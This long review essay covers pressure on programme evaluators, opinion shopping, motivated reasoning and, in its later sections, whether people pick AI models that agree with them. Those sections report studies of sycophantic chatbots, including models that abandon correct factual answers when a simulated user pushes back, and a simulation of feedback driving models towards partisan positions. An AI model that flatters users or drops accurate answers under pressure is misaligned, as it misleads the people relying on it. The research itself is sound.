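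For *You Want Me to Do WHAT?*, Morris and Clark (2013) sent an anonymous survey to a random sample of more than 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association, and 37% replied. Of those, 42% had at some time felt pressure from a client or another important participant to misrepresent their findings, and 70% of this group had felt it more than once. The pressure was usually to make the results look better.

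People who had felt pressure may have been more willing to reply. The figure for the whole sample would be about 16% if none of the members who ignored the survey had ever felt pressure, and 79% if all of them had. The true figure is probably well inside this range, but the 42% is less certain than the size of the survey suggests.

Pressure often fails. Respondents thought it had led to misrepresentation in 16% of the episodes they described. The true share may be higher, since respondents would have to admit that they signed a misleading report or let someone change it. But the surveys give no reason to think that most sponsored evaluations are knowingly false. In nearly 40% of episodes, respondents believed the person pressing them knew the request amounted to misrepresentation. In the rest, that person may have sincerely thought the evaluator was being unfair.

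*Don't tell me cause it hurts* (Pleger and Sager, 2016) found that about half of the evaluators who answered a survey in Switzerland had experienced pressure, 90% of them more than once. According to the abstract, 60% had been asked to distort the content of their results, presumably 60% of those who had experienced pressure. Pressure was more common in evaluations of finished programmes, where owners have more to lose from the evaluator's verdict, than in those meant to improve a programme or assess a plan.

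*Unabhängigkeit von Evaluationen* (Stockmann, Meyer and Schenke, 2011) found that attempts to influence German evaluators were frequent but usually subtle. *Prone to Pressure* (Pleger and Sager, 2016), a summary of the research for Social Science Space, reports that 49% of the German evaluators who had been pressured had experienced it in more than one evaluation.

*Are some countries more prone to pressure evaluators than others?* (Pleger, Sager and colleagues, 2017) compared the American, Swiss and German surveys with one from Britain. In all four countries, the person who commissioned the evaluation was the main source of pressure. The surveys asked different groups different questions, so the percentages are poor evidence of which country's clients behave worst. For example, the LSE GV314 Group asked only about particular government projects.

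#### The clients' side

Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn (2023), in *Don't you forget about me*, surveyed American clients who had commissioned evaluations. They emailed more than 55,000 people who might have commissioned one, as well as 1,000 members of the American Evaluation Association, and got 62 usable cases. Most of the people they emailed had probably never commissioned an evaluation, so this is not a normal response rate. But 62 volunteers cannot represent American clients in general, and many skipped some questions.

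The clients' answers are still useful, because they have little reason to falsely admit to bad behaviour. Of 27 who answered, 17 had asked an evaluator to rephrase a judgement, eight to leave out parts of a report, and seven to make the presentation more positive. Of 18 clients who answered a question about how they responded to an unsatisfactory evaluation, four had told the evaluator that they would not be considered for future work.

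None of the 32 clients who answered a separate question remembered an evaluator accusing them of pressure, although two were unsure. Evaluators may tell researchers about pressure but not raise it with the client. Clients may also see ordinary feedback in a conversation that the evaluator experienced as pressure. Swiss clients in an earlier survey were often unaware that evaluators felt pressured.

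Some client requests to change an evaluation report are reasonable. *How to Manage Pressure to Change Reports* (2019) argues that evaluators should not be above criticism, even though clients must not ask them to distort findings. A client may know that an evaluator has counted a closed school as a failure or misunderstood how staff were trained. Correcting such an error can make the report more favourable and more accurate. Schmidli and colleagues judge a request mainly by whether it violates scientific standards, which is a better test than whether the client would benefit.

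Surveys of pressure on evaluators probably miss much of the sponsor's influence, because an owner who has picked a lenient evaluator, an easy test and a weak comparison group has little need to press for changes to the draft. Page (2013), in *There is sufficient evidence to suggest Whitehall is leaning on researchers*, concludes that pressure from British officials had little systematic effect on academics' conclusions. Even if he is right, officials could have influenced the results by choosing what to evaluate.

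### Biased results or better delivery

*No Effects in Independent Prevention Trials* (Eisner, 2009) considers two explanations for the larger effects found in developers' studies of crime prevention programmes. On the "cynical view", developers have a financial or personal stake in success, which biases how they analyse and report the results. On the "high fidelity" view, the programme works better in developers' studies because they make sure that staff deliver it as designed. An independent evaluator may be testing a version with untrained staff and missed sessions.

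Comparing developers' studies with independent ones cannot separate these explanations, because the two kinds of study differ in both delivery and analysis. A better test would let the developer run the programme and have an outsider choose the measures, analyse the data and publish the results.

Suppose fully independent studies find an effect of 0.10 and developers' own studies find 0.17. The mixed study should find about 0.10 if the cynical view is right, because the outsider removes the bias, and about 0.17 if the high fidelity view is right. A result of 0.14 would suggest that delivery accounts for 0.04 of the 0.07 gap and bias accounts for the other 0.03. The table gives this prediction and three others.

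| Comparison | Cynical view predicts | High fidelity view predicts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer delivers, outsider evaluates | Effect falls to the independent level | Effect stays high | British trials of restorative justice come close, but the developers influenced the analysis |
| Only studies with equally good delivery | Gap remains | Gap disappears | Tested in education for who wrote the test, rather than who paid |
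| Developer's test against an independent test | Gap is larger on the developer's test | Gap is similar if both tests cover what the programme teaches | Effects in education are larger on tests that are not independent |
| Withheld results included | Gap shrinks | Gap stays the same | Some evidence that developers bury results |

The evidence on tests partly supports the cynical view. Several meta-analyses in education found that effects remained larger on researchers' own tests after allowing for how well staff had delivered the programme, so better delivery does not fully explain the difference. But a programme may improve exactly what it teaches, so a larger effect on a test closely matched to the programme need not reflect bias.

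#### Trials that found the opposite

Sherman and Strang (2009), in *Testing for Analysts’ Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, object that Eisner looked for bias in only one direction. An independent evaluator may want to expose a popular programme or expect a negative result to attract more attention. Sherman and Strang also suggest that developers might choose sites where they already expect competent partners. Good delivery would then lead to the developer's involvement rather than result from it.

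Sherman and Strang's main example is restorative justice, in which offenders meet their victims or discuss the harm they caused and how to repair it. Of 12 randomized trials, the eight that independent evaluators analysed showed more benefit than the four that the developers analysed. Sherman and Strang had designed or directed these trials, so they had an interest in the argument as well as unusual knowledge of what happened.

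For seven of the eight, all in Britain, they ran the programme and Joanna Shapland of Sheffield University evaluated it, which is close to the mixed study described above. But when the government asked them to comment on a draft, Sherman objected that it measured only whether offenders had been reconvicted, and suggested also counting how many times. If half the offenders in each group were reconvicted, but those in the programme averaged 1.46 reconvictions instead of 2, the draft's measure would show no benefit while Sherman's would show a 27% reduction.

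Shapland added the analysis, which found 27% fewer reconvictions across the seven trials. No single trial's result was statistically significant, but the combined result was (*p* = 0.01). Sherman may well have been right that the extra measure was more informative, but he proposed it after seeing a draft, and it helped his programme. The trials are therefore weak evidence that an independent evaluation will be free of the developer's influence. Sherman and Strang add that published reports rarely contain such detail, which makes it hard for later researchers to classify a study as independent.

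Research on policing also complicates Eisner's contrast. In 2012, criminologists pooled 42 studies of police strategies against crime and found that effects were no larger when evaluators were more involved in designing the strategy or solving problems with its delivery. They took this as evidence against the cynical view, but it also counts against the high fidelity view, which likewise predicts larger effects when evaluators help with delivery. Police researchers may have had less to gain than developers who sell a programme, or their involvement may have been just enough to keep difficult experiments from failing.

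#### Which result a buyer should use

Even if developers deliver their programmes better, a school will get the result in the developer's study only if it gets the same training, supervision and support. In the earlier example, a school that uses its own staff should expect something closer to 0.10 than 0.17, whichever of Eisner's explanations is right. The developer's figure is useful to a school that can buy the same support, provided an independent evaluator has confirmed that the support produces the larger effect.

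## Seeking agreement for one's own reassurance

Someone who asks one friend after another until one approves of a plan is both the client and the audience for the advice. They have also heard from every friend who didn't approve, so it is less obvious how the one approval could persuade them than how a developer's evaluation could persuade a school, which cannot see the studies the developer left out.

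Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, argues that people cannot intentionally bias an inquiry towards what they would like to believe. Bayes' rule gives some support for this. The lenient adviser in the earlier example approves 95% of good plans and 80% of bad ones, so a client whose plan is as likely to be good as bad has an 87.5% chance of approval. But approval would raise the probability that the plan is good only to 0.54, while refusal would lower it to 0.20. Weighted by the chance of each answer, these probabilities average 0.50, the client's starting point.

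Stopping at a welcome answer does not change this. Suppose the client asks up to three of the stricter advisers from the earlier examples, who approve 80% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, and stops at the first approval. If the client counts every reply, their confidence that the plan is good will again average 0.50.

Real people may be persuaded because they forget or ignore the refusals, stop looking sooner after good news, or want comfort more than they want to be right. In each case, an adviser's approval may help by giving them a reason. In *The case for motivated reasoning*, Kunda (1990) proposed that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only as far as they can construct seemingly reasonable justifications for them.

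### Losing track of the refusals

If the client in the last example counts any approval as if it were the only reply, the average probability rises from 0.50 to 0.60. The client has an 82% chance of getting at least one approval from the three advisers, and each time this happens, the client raises the probability to 0.73. A client may also remember a refusal but explain it away, perhaps by deciding that the adviser was in a bad mood.

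There is little direct evidence that people forget they chose sources likely to agree with them. The closest may be research on false consensus, in which people overestimate how many others share their views. *Conservative bias, selective political exposure and truly false consensus beliefs*, a study of opinion in Germany about refugees, suggests that choosing agreeable media contributes to this overestimate. But readers could remember choosing their sources and still make this mistake, because they do not realise how unusual those sources are.

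Salow also uses his argument to defend the disputed principle that people's evidence always includes the facts about what their evidence is. Ordinary memory does not satisfy this principle, since a client can forget two refusals without noticing.

### Stopping sooner after good news

*Motivated Skepticism* (1992), by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, reports three experiments on whether people need less information to accept a conclusion they prefer. In a medical experiment, described in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, Ditto and Lopez told participants they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put saliva on a test strip and watched for a colour change. Some believed a change would mean they were healthy, and others that it would mean they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper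 and never changed, so the first group got bad news and the second got good news.

Participants who received bad news took longer to accept that the test was finished and were more likely to repeat it. They also thought of more irregularities in their lives that might have affected the result, and rated the test as less accurate.

In another experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with unflattering information about him, one at a time, and could stop whenever they had made up their minds. Those who liked the student kept looking for something good to say about him, while those who disliked him stopped after a few cards, according to Decision Science News.

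Retesting only after a bad result can be sensible. Suppose 5% of people have a deficiency and a test is right 90% of the time. Someone with a bad result has only a 32% chance of being deficient, so a second test is worthwhile. Someone with a good result has a 0.6% chance and can reasonably skip it. Participants who expected to be healthy may have had the same reason to doubt a bad result, whatever they hoped for.

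A later experiment, *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, suggests that wishful thinking affects people even when they are paid to be accurate, which makes the effect harder to explain as a preference for comfort. Participants drew samples to work out whether they were in a state that brought more rewards than losses or the reverse. They could not change their state, and earned the most by judging it correctly. They still leaned towards believing they were in the better state, and needed a smaller proportion of supporting evidence to conclude this than to conclude they were in the worse one.

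People may also stop early without wanting a particular answer. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* describes seven studies with more than 2,000 participants. Typically, some participants saw the evidence piece by piece and stopped when they had made up their minds. Others saw a sample and predicted how many pieces they would need, and they tended to predict too many. A client who sincerely plans to hear five advisers may therefore feel sure after one. If that adviser approves, the client may never notice that they would have kept searching after a refusal.

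### Two people who each ask three advisers

Suppose Anna and Ben each have a plan that is as likely to be good as bad, and each consults the stricter advisers described above. Anna decided beforehand to ask three, while Ben decided to keep asking until one approved. In both cases, the first two advisers reject the plan and the third approves it.

If Anna and Ben both remember all three replies, they should be equally confident, because only the opinions themselves are evidence. Ben's intention to stop at an approval did not change what any of his advisers thought of his plan. Two refusals and one approval leave a probability of 0.18 that the plan is good, even though Anna would have asked three advisers in any case. An outsider who saw only the approval would have reason to distrust Ben's search, but Ben has heard the refusals and can take them into account.

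Suppose that a month later each remembers only that they asked three advisers and that the last one approved. Anna's other two advisers may have approved or refused. If she would have forgotten their approvals as easily as their refusals, her probability should be 0.73, based on the one reply she remembers. Ben knows that he would have stopped at an earlier approval, so he can infer that the first two advisers refused, and his probability is still 0.18.

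Anna and Ben now remember the same opinion and the same number of advisers, but they should have very different levels of confidence. The objection was right that evidence about the plan comes only from the advisers' opinions, but it left out that Ben can work out two forgotten opinions from his stopping rule, while Anna can't from hers. If Ben also forgets how many advisers he asked, he knows only that he got the approval he was bound to get eventually, so he should go back to 0.50.

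Ben is most likely to go wrong by reasoning as if he were Anna. He could prevent this by writing down each reply as he hears it. He could then stop whenever he liked, as long as he gave the refusals their proper weight.

### Comfort, accuracy and the choice of what to read

A person who seeks reassurance about a lump can be comforted by it without being persuaded, and still book a scan. To tell comfort from persuasion, researchers would need to know what people believe or do after hearing the advice. Most have studied an earlier step, selective exposure, in which people choose information based on whether it supports what they already think or do.

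*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants. In a typical experiment, people stated an opinion or made a decision, then chose articles from a list of titles, half of which supported their position. On average, they preferred information that agreed with them, with an effect size of 0.36. In a choice between two articles, an effect of that size would mean about 66% of people choosing the one that agreed with them. Albarracín told the Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out the other side about one time in three.

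The average covers a wide range of results. The preference was weaker under several conditions:

- when people had just received support for their view
- when the view did not touch their values or they held it without much conviction
- when the information on offer was of low quality
- when the people choosing were less closed-minded
- when they were confident in their view.

Most of these conditions make disagreement less threatening, so they fit the idea that people choose agreeing information to defend themselves. In a 1965 study by Berkowitz, people whose view had just received support strongly preferred opposing information (an effect of −1.50), while those who had faced a strong challenge preferred agreeing information (1.04). But the pattern for confidence has exceptions. In two studies that Brechan reported in 2002, more confident participants preferred agreeing information more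 strongly. Hart and colleagues note that confidence often goes together with commitment, which should strengthen that preference.

The preference reversed when opposing information helped people achieve a current goal. Someone preparing for a debate, for example, needs to know the other side's arguments. Hart and colleagues also expected people to be less biased when an important outcome depended on being right, but they do not list this among their main findings. High stakes may make people want the truth but also fear an unwelcome answer more.

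Choosing agreeable reading can be rational. A person with good reason to believe something may expect most articles against it to be poor, and skip them to save time. When an article is both agreeable and comforting, it is also hard to tell which quality attracted the reader. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* looked at health information, where the two can conflict because someone may believe that a treatment or habit is harmful and hope to be wrong. People who faced a suggested threat to their health tended to choose reassuring information. The researchers think this preference for reassurance may override the wish to defend an opinion, though they call their conclusions tentative. If they are right, some people who seem to be looking for agreement would give up their opinion for a more comforting one.

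According to *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, researchers assumed for decades that people favoured supporting information only after making a decision, because until then they had nothing to defend. Researchers have more recently begun to look for the same bias in people who are still deciding. It would be surprising if a strong preference for one option had no effect until people made their decision.

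### Chief executives whose firms are doing badly

When a firm falls behind its competitors, its chief executive's beliefs about strategy are challenged, which is one of the conditions that strengthened the preference for agreement in the experiments. In *Getting by with the Advice of Their Friends*, McDonald and Westphal (2003) studied whom such executives ask for advice. They sent a questionnaire to the heads of 600 large US companies in January 1999 and had usable data on 241. The executives named the top managers at other companies whom they had asked for advice on strategy in the past year, and said which were friends and which were acquaintances. When the advisers were asked the same question, their answers matched the executives' 94% of the time.

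On average, the chief executives had sought this kind of advice about nine times in the year, and three quarters of the conversations were with friends. Those at poorly performing firms turned more to friends, managers in their own industry and people with a similar professional background, such as finance or marketing, and less to acquaintances and managers in other industries. They did not consistently seek more or less advice overall.

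The shift towards friends was modest. McDonald and Westphal's estimates imply that when a firm performed one standard deviation worse, its chief executive consulted friends about 11% more often and other people about 10% less often. The shift towards the executive's own industry was larger, with about 31% more conversations with people inside it and 19% fewer with people outside.

The researchers then measured how much each firm changed its range of products and its spread across countries over the next two years. Firms changed less when their chief executives relied more on friends, and more when the executives consulted more acquaintances. Among firms already doing badly, advice from friends and people similar to the chief executive was also followed by worse performance three or four years later. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the lack of change in strategy.

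McDonald and Westphal infer that friends approved of the existing strategy, because friends tend to think alike and expect support from each other, but they did not measure what the advisers said. The friends could have given sharp criticism that the chief executives ignored. Executives in trouble may also choose friends for their discretion, since an acquaintance might tell others how worried they are. And an executive who has already decided to keep the strategy may call friends for reassurance, in which case the advice did not cause the lack of change. The later fall in performance is evidence that keeping the strategy was often a mistake, but not that different advice would have led the executives to change it.

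The pattern may also hold inside firms. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Confirming behaviour* (2020) describes a study in which chief executives of firms with poor financial results consulted internal advisers who were less likely to offer fresh insight.

McDonald, Khanna and Westphal (2008), in *Getting them to think outside the circle*, found that incentives and monitoring by the board can encourage chief executives to seek advice outside the firm from people who are not friends or whose backgrounds differ from their own. They also found that this ultimately improved the firm's performance. A board that wants its chief executive to hear objections may therefore do better to ask whom the executive has consulted than how many people.

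## Whether people pick the AI model that agrees with them

A chief executive has only so many friends who run other companies, but anyone with a phone can ask several AI models the same question in a few minutes, often for free. It is less clear how many people shop around this way, because the first model they ask may agree with them anyway.

A sycophantic model adjusts its answers to agree with or flatter the user, whereas a user who shops for opinions chooses a model because it agrees with them. If one model argues for rent control and another argues against it, no matter who asks, neither is sycophantic, but a tenant who uses the first because it supports rent control is opinion shopping. An employee whose company allows only one model can't shop, though that model may still flatter them. Sycophancy may reduce shopping, since a user who gets agreement from the first model has little reason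 to try a second.

People may like a model more after it agrees with them, and they may go back to it, but they are opinion shopping only if they choose it over a rival because they expect it to agree. A user can enjoy a flattering model and still prefer a blunt one for a tax question, or return to a model out of habit or because they have paid for a year's subscription. Researchers have mostly measured liking and returning, which are easier to study.

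### Choosing a model by its politics

Politics is a natural place to look for people choosing a model that agrees with them, because they can see that models differ. According to *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model tested except xAI's Grok. The pattern varied by issue, and on a few issues most models' answers leaned conservative. Overall, conservative users have some reason to look for an alternative to most models, and Grok is the obvious one.

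In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots from the same model. They gave one left-leaning instructions and the other right-leaning ones, and restricted each to news outlets on its own side. They then asked 293 American adults to choose one chatbot to check eight political headlines. Participants saw only a list of example outlets for each, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other.

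Of the liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. But 75.4% of moderates also chose the left-leaning one, so it must have had some appeal besides agreement, perhaps because more people recognised or trusted its outlets. Compared with moderates, liberals were 13 percentage points more likely to choose it and conservatives were 40 points less likely. By that measure, conservatives had a stronger preference than liberals for the chatbot that shared their politics, even though a smaller percentage of them chose it. The comparison would be misleading if the self-described moderates leaned left in their choice of news.

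Participants chose a chatbot before seeing any answers. A conservative who believes that Fox News is more accurate than MSNBC would pick the right-leaning chatbot even if they only wanted accurate answers. The left-leaning chatbot was slightly more accurate, correctly labelling 88–91% of true headlines across two experiments, compared with 80–86% for the right-leaning one, but participants could not have known that from the list of outlets.

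Using a politically congenial chatbot also did not guarantee a congenial answer, because both chatbots usually gave the right verdict whichever side it helped. They had to cite independent fact-checkers where possible. In He and colleagues' other experiment, 412 people had to use both chatbots in turn. Their trust in a headline generally moved with the verdict, whichever chatbot gave it. The chatbot's politics had a small effect when it confirmed a true headline that was awkward for the participant's own side, but no detectable effect for false headlines. When people had chosen their chatbot and it wrongly called a true headline false, their trust in the headline still fell by about one point on a five-point scale, so choosing the less accurate chatbot could mislead them.

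Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. On the social media platform X, users can ask either of two chatbots, Grok or Perplexity, to check a post. Preliminary work by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, cited by He and colleagues, found that Republicans tended to choose Grok. Grok's developers had openly configured it to be "not woke", so users knew from its reputation what to expect.

#### Paying people to be accurate

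*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Heseltine and co-authors that tested whether paying people for right answers weakens their preference for an AI model they find congenial. In the experiment, 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then chose one system for a task in which accurate answers earned money. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the later, paid one.

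The payment did not remove the sorting. It may not have caused the increase either, since participants had also seen more of the models by then. With only two models, a gap of 19.9 points would mean that about 60% of each party chose the more congenial one, a little below the 66% that the earlier experiments on choosing what to read would imply.

The result is hard to interpret because a Republican who thinks Grok is the most truthful model will choose it when money depends on the truth. That person is not giving up accuracy for agreement, so they would not be opinion shopping under the definition used for auditors. But they may have judged Grok's accuracy by how often it agreed with them. If so, as the audience for its advice, they would have much the same reason to discount it as if they had shopped for agreement.

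Participants returned to a model they had preferred earlier 71% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random among four. Törnberg and colleagues' estimates from the experiment imply return rates of about 77% among participants who saw the models' real names and 65% among those who saw neutral labels. Brand names therefore explain only a small part of the loyalty. The rest could come from political fit, clearer writing or familiarity, and Törnberg and colleagues warn against treating it as pure habit.

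A model's name may still affect whether people choose by politics at all. People often avoid sources from outside their own social group, even when group membership is irrelevant to the question. A preprint, *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection*, argues that AI can get around this bias. That advantage would presumably be smaller for a model that the public associates with one party.

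Models may also differ less in use than in tests. Researchers usually measure political bias by giving a model a fixed questionnaire, and these audits typically place leading models on the left. But Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that such audits partly measure how a model adapts to the kind of person who seems to be asking. A conservative who talks to one of these models at length might find it closer to their own views than its audit score suggests, and so have less reason to switch to another.

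### Whether people want more flattery than they get

Sycophancy is easier to vary than politics, because a researcher can change a model's instructions and leave everything else the same. In *Science* in 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported that after people discussed interpersonal conflicts with a model, their stated willingness to use it again was 13% higher when it was sycophantic than when it was instructed not to be. Saying they would use a model again doesn't show that they would choose it over another.

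Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, added an ordinary model to the comparison. They created four versions of one model: an "objective" version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, a mildly sycophantic one, a strongly sycophantic one, and an ordinary one with no such instructions. The 200 participants each discussed three policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one version.

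People rated the objective version lower than the ordinary one for respect, satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41 on a five-point scale) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). They rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. People reported less confidence in their opinion after 14% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 4% with the ordinary one, which may partly explain the objective version's lower ratings.

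In separate tests without human participants, Naveed and Fain had a simulated user press each version to abandon its answers to factual questions. The objective version, which people liked least, ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. But the people who gave the ratings were discussing opinions and never saw these tests, so nobody knowingly preferred a wrong answer.

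Tone may explain some of the ratings. The objective version was instructed to stay respectful but also to point out problems in the user's reasoning, and the study can't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of its tone. Since each person used only one version, the results also don't show which one people would have chosen if given the choice.

#### A choice that could count

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which about 1,500 Americans each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how much money to give a stranger, how to invest savings or how much tax a household owes. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made some of the decisions alone, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and some after talking to one instructed to help them feel confident in that leaning, so they could compare the two chatbots.

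The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given argument if that argument supported their leaning. The extra instruction increased this difference to 59 points.

Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They also chose whether to have a later conversation with the same chatbot or a different one, knowing that the researchers would honor the choice for 1% of them. The extra sycophancy made them less willing to talk to the same chatbot again, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the ratings (*p* < 0.10). For anyone whose choice was honored, asking for a different chatbot changed the underlying model as well as the instructions. The choices therefore may not reflect sycophancy alone, and a 1% chance of having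 the choice honored gave participants little incentive to think hard about it.

These experiments suggest that people like some agreement but that ordinary models already provide as much as they want. People preferred Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic model to one that avoided sycophancy. They also preferred Naveed and Fain's ordinary model to the objective one. On three sets of questions, that ordinary model gave the answer matching the user's stated view 72–80% of the time, where a neutral model would do so 50% of the time. Beyond that level, more flattery brought no measurable gain in one study and a loss in the other. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that existing models may be close to what users like best. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and found an average level of sycophancy similar to their ordinary chatbot's, with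 no clear trend over time.

#### Agreeable advice that changes minds

People who like an agreeable model do not necessarily become more set in their views. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the final choices of participants who had leaned in opposite directions. Talking to the ordinary chatbot left the two groups 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they were without any AI. The more sycophantic chatbot brought them together less, but did not leave them significantly further apart than having no conversation.

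The researchers had asked 249 specialists to predict the result, and 82% wrongly expected the ordinary chatbot to push people further in the direction they already favoured. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot gave people useful information in agreeable language. When a decision had a right answer, talking to the chatbot improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

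These findings may depend largely on which decisions were studied. Few people have a strong personal stake in how a stranger's prize money is divided or what a household owes in tax, and on many of the tasks participants earned a bonus for getting closer to the right answer. Someone who has decided to leave their husband and wants to hear that they are right has a strong personal stake and no bonus for accuracy.

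### When people chose the adviser who disagreed

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, came closer to decisions of that kind, and found that the most popular adviser was the one that recommended against what people seemed to want. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. In one dilemma, a parent must choose between a promotion and more time with the children. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, the replies were:

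- keep the family time, because being present is how you care for your children
- keep the family time, because refusing now leaves you free for a bigger offer later
- take the promotion, because the extra money is how you will care for them in the long run.

Participants chose which adviser they would ask if they faced a similar decision. The third kind, which shared their values but recommended the other option, received 40% of the choices. The first kind received 31% and the second 29%.

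Most people still chose an adviser that backed the favoured decision. The two that did so won 60% between them, leaving 40% for the third, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. The fairest comparison is between the first and third advisers, which appealed to the same values and differed only in what they recommended. Among people who chose one of those two, about 56% preferred the one recommending the opposite decision, a statistically significant but mild preference (*p* = 0.006).

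It is also unclear whether the third adviser disagreed with anyone. Park and colleagues didn't ask participants what they would do. They assumed that a person who scored higher on caring than on achievement in the questionnaire would keep the family time. Some of these people may have wanted the promotion. The third adviser would have given them permission to take it and a caring reason for doing so, which is close to legitimating advice. The preference for this adviser was stronger in dilemmas that set concern for others against personal success than in the rest, which would be expected if some people were looking for such permission. The data also fit the explanation Park and colleagues prefer, that people wanted an alternative they had not considered, framed in terms they accepted.

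The preference did not last when participants imagined using the advisers for new tasks. Among participants who picked an adviser, the balance shifted by 12.9 points from the third kind towards the first, and no kind was reliably ahead. The share who wanted no adviser was 12% when they would only consult it and 38% when it would act for them. People may welcome an unexpected argument when they make the decision themselves, but be warier of an adviser that might carry out a wrong decision. All of these choices were hypothetical.

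### Why the experiments point in different directions

One difference between the studies is what people knew when they chose. In the fact-checking experiment, they had only the names of news outlets, so they had to choose by reputation. Park and colleagues' participants could read the full replies and prefer the more interesting argument. A new argument is more useful to read than one the reader has already thought of, but people can't tell from a brand name which kind a model will provide. Selection for agreement should therefore be stronger when people choose a model in advance, as they do when they subscribe, than when they compare finished answers.

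The subject also affects which model people choose. In earlier research, commitments like political identity strengthened people's preference for reading things they agreed with, and people sorted themselves among models most clearly by politics. A stranger's dilemma or an investment puzzle doesn't threaten anyone's view of themselves. The effect of stakes is less clear, because paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to choose the model they believe is accurate, and people on opposite sides can believe this of different models.

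None of these experiments tests the central case, in which someone fears their own plan is bad and can choose between a model known to be supportive and one known to be critical. There is fairly good evidence that people choose models that share their politics, but much less that they switch models to get a private decision approved.

### How sorted users could push models apart

People's choice of AI model might change the answers models give, whereas choosing among auditors does not directly change what accounting firms believe. The difference arises because developers train models partly on feedback. In a common method, a person compares two answers to the same question, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred one. If each company trained its models mainly on feedback from its own users, and those users had chosen models according to their politics,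 the models' answers would move closer to their users' views. The next users would then have more reason to choose the same way. Törnberg and colleagues call this loop the "centrifugal alignment spiral".

One experiment tested whether users' feedback changes a model's behaviour. A model wrote eight answers to each of 500 political questions from American opinion surveys, and synthetic users judged them. Synthetic Democrats preferred the answer most popular among real Democrats in the survey and rejected the least popular, and synthetic Republicans did the same for Republicans. One copy of the model was trained on feedback from an audience that was 90% Democratic, and a second copy on feedback from one that was 90% Republican.

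The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions, choosing those that divide the parties most. They repeated the experiment five times with each of three model families. On average, the two copies answered 41% of the questions differently for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B.

Some of that difference may be random, because two copies can diverge even when they learn from the same audience, and the main experiment had no such pair for comparison. The direction of the difference is better evidence, because in all five runs for each family, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave answers that were more popular with Democrats. If the direction were random, the chance of this happening for a given family would be 1 in 32.

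The size of the effect depended heavily on the set-up. With gentler training, the copies differed on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. The audiences were also split 90/10, which is more lopsided than people's choices would produce. Törnberg and colleagues describe this split as a stress test, not an estimate of the present market. Based on the two-model version of the paid experiment, each model's audience would be split about 60/40. The fact-checking experiment implies stronger sorting. With equal numbers of liberals and conservatives and no moderates, 71% of the left-leaning chatbot's users would be liberal and 85% of the right-leaning one's would be conservative.

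The effects spread beyond the training questions. When the researchers removed every question about economic policy from the training, for example, the two copies of Qwen still disagreed about it. Across four subjects excluded this way, the copies differed on 34–40% of questions, depending on the wording of the instructions. The other two model families showed weaker and less consistent effects.

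#### Pooling the feedback

A developer could break the loop by training every model on feedback from the whole population. Törnberg and colleagues tried this with a smaller version of Qwen, gradually replacing each copy's own audience with a shared one.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
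| All | 3.8% |

They ran each condition only once. In a related test, the same set-up without pooling gave 26.9% instead of 31.9%, so a five-point gap could easily be chance. The fall from 31.9% to 3.8% is far too large to be chance. The 3.8% is also a rough guide to how much two copies of this small model differ when they have the same audience.

The same caution applies to the finding that differences grow as feedback accumulates. Divergence rose from 20.6% to 26.9% to 32.9% as the number of synthetic users per question went from 10 to 20 to 50, but each increase is about as large as the difference between the two runs without pooling.

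#### What the simulation adds

To see what would happen over many rounds, the researchers simulated 5,000 users and four models. Everyone has a political position between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and users tend to choose the model nearest to them. After each round, a model's position changes according to this rule:

new position = old position + 0.05 × (users' average − old position) − 0.01 × old position

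The second term pulls the model towards its users, and the third pulls it back towards the centre. Suppose a model starts at −0.10 and its users average −0.30. Its next position is −0.10 − 0.010 + 0.001, or −0.109. If its users stayed the same, it would settle at −0.25, where the two pulls balance. But as it moves left, it attracts users who are further left, which moves it further. If every model instead learned from the average of all users, which is close to zero, they would all drift back to the centre.

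In the main simulation, small accidental differences between the models at the start grew into lasting ones without any company deciding to make a partisan product. The models generally kept their original order from left to right.

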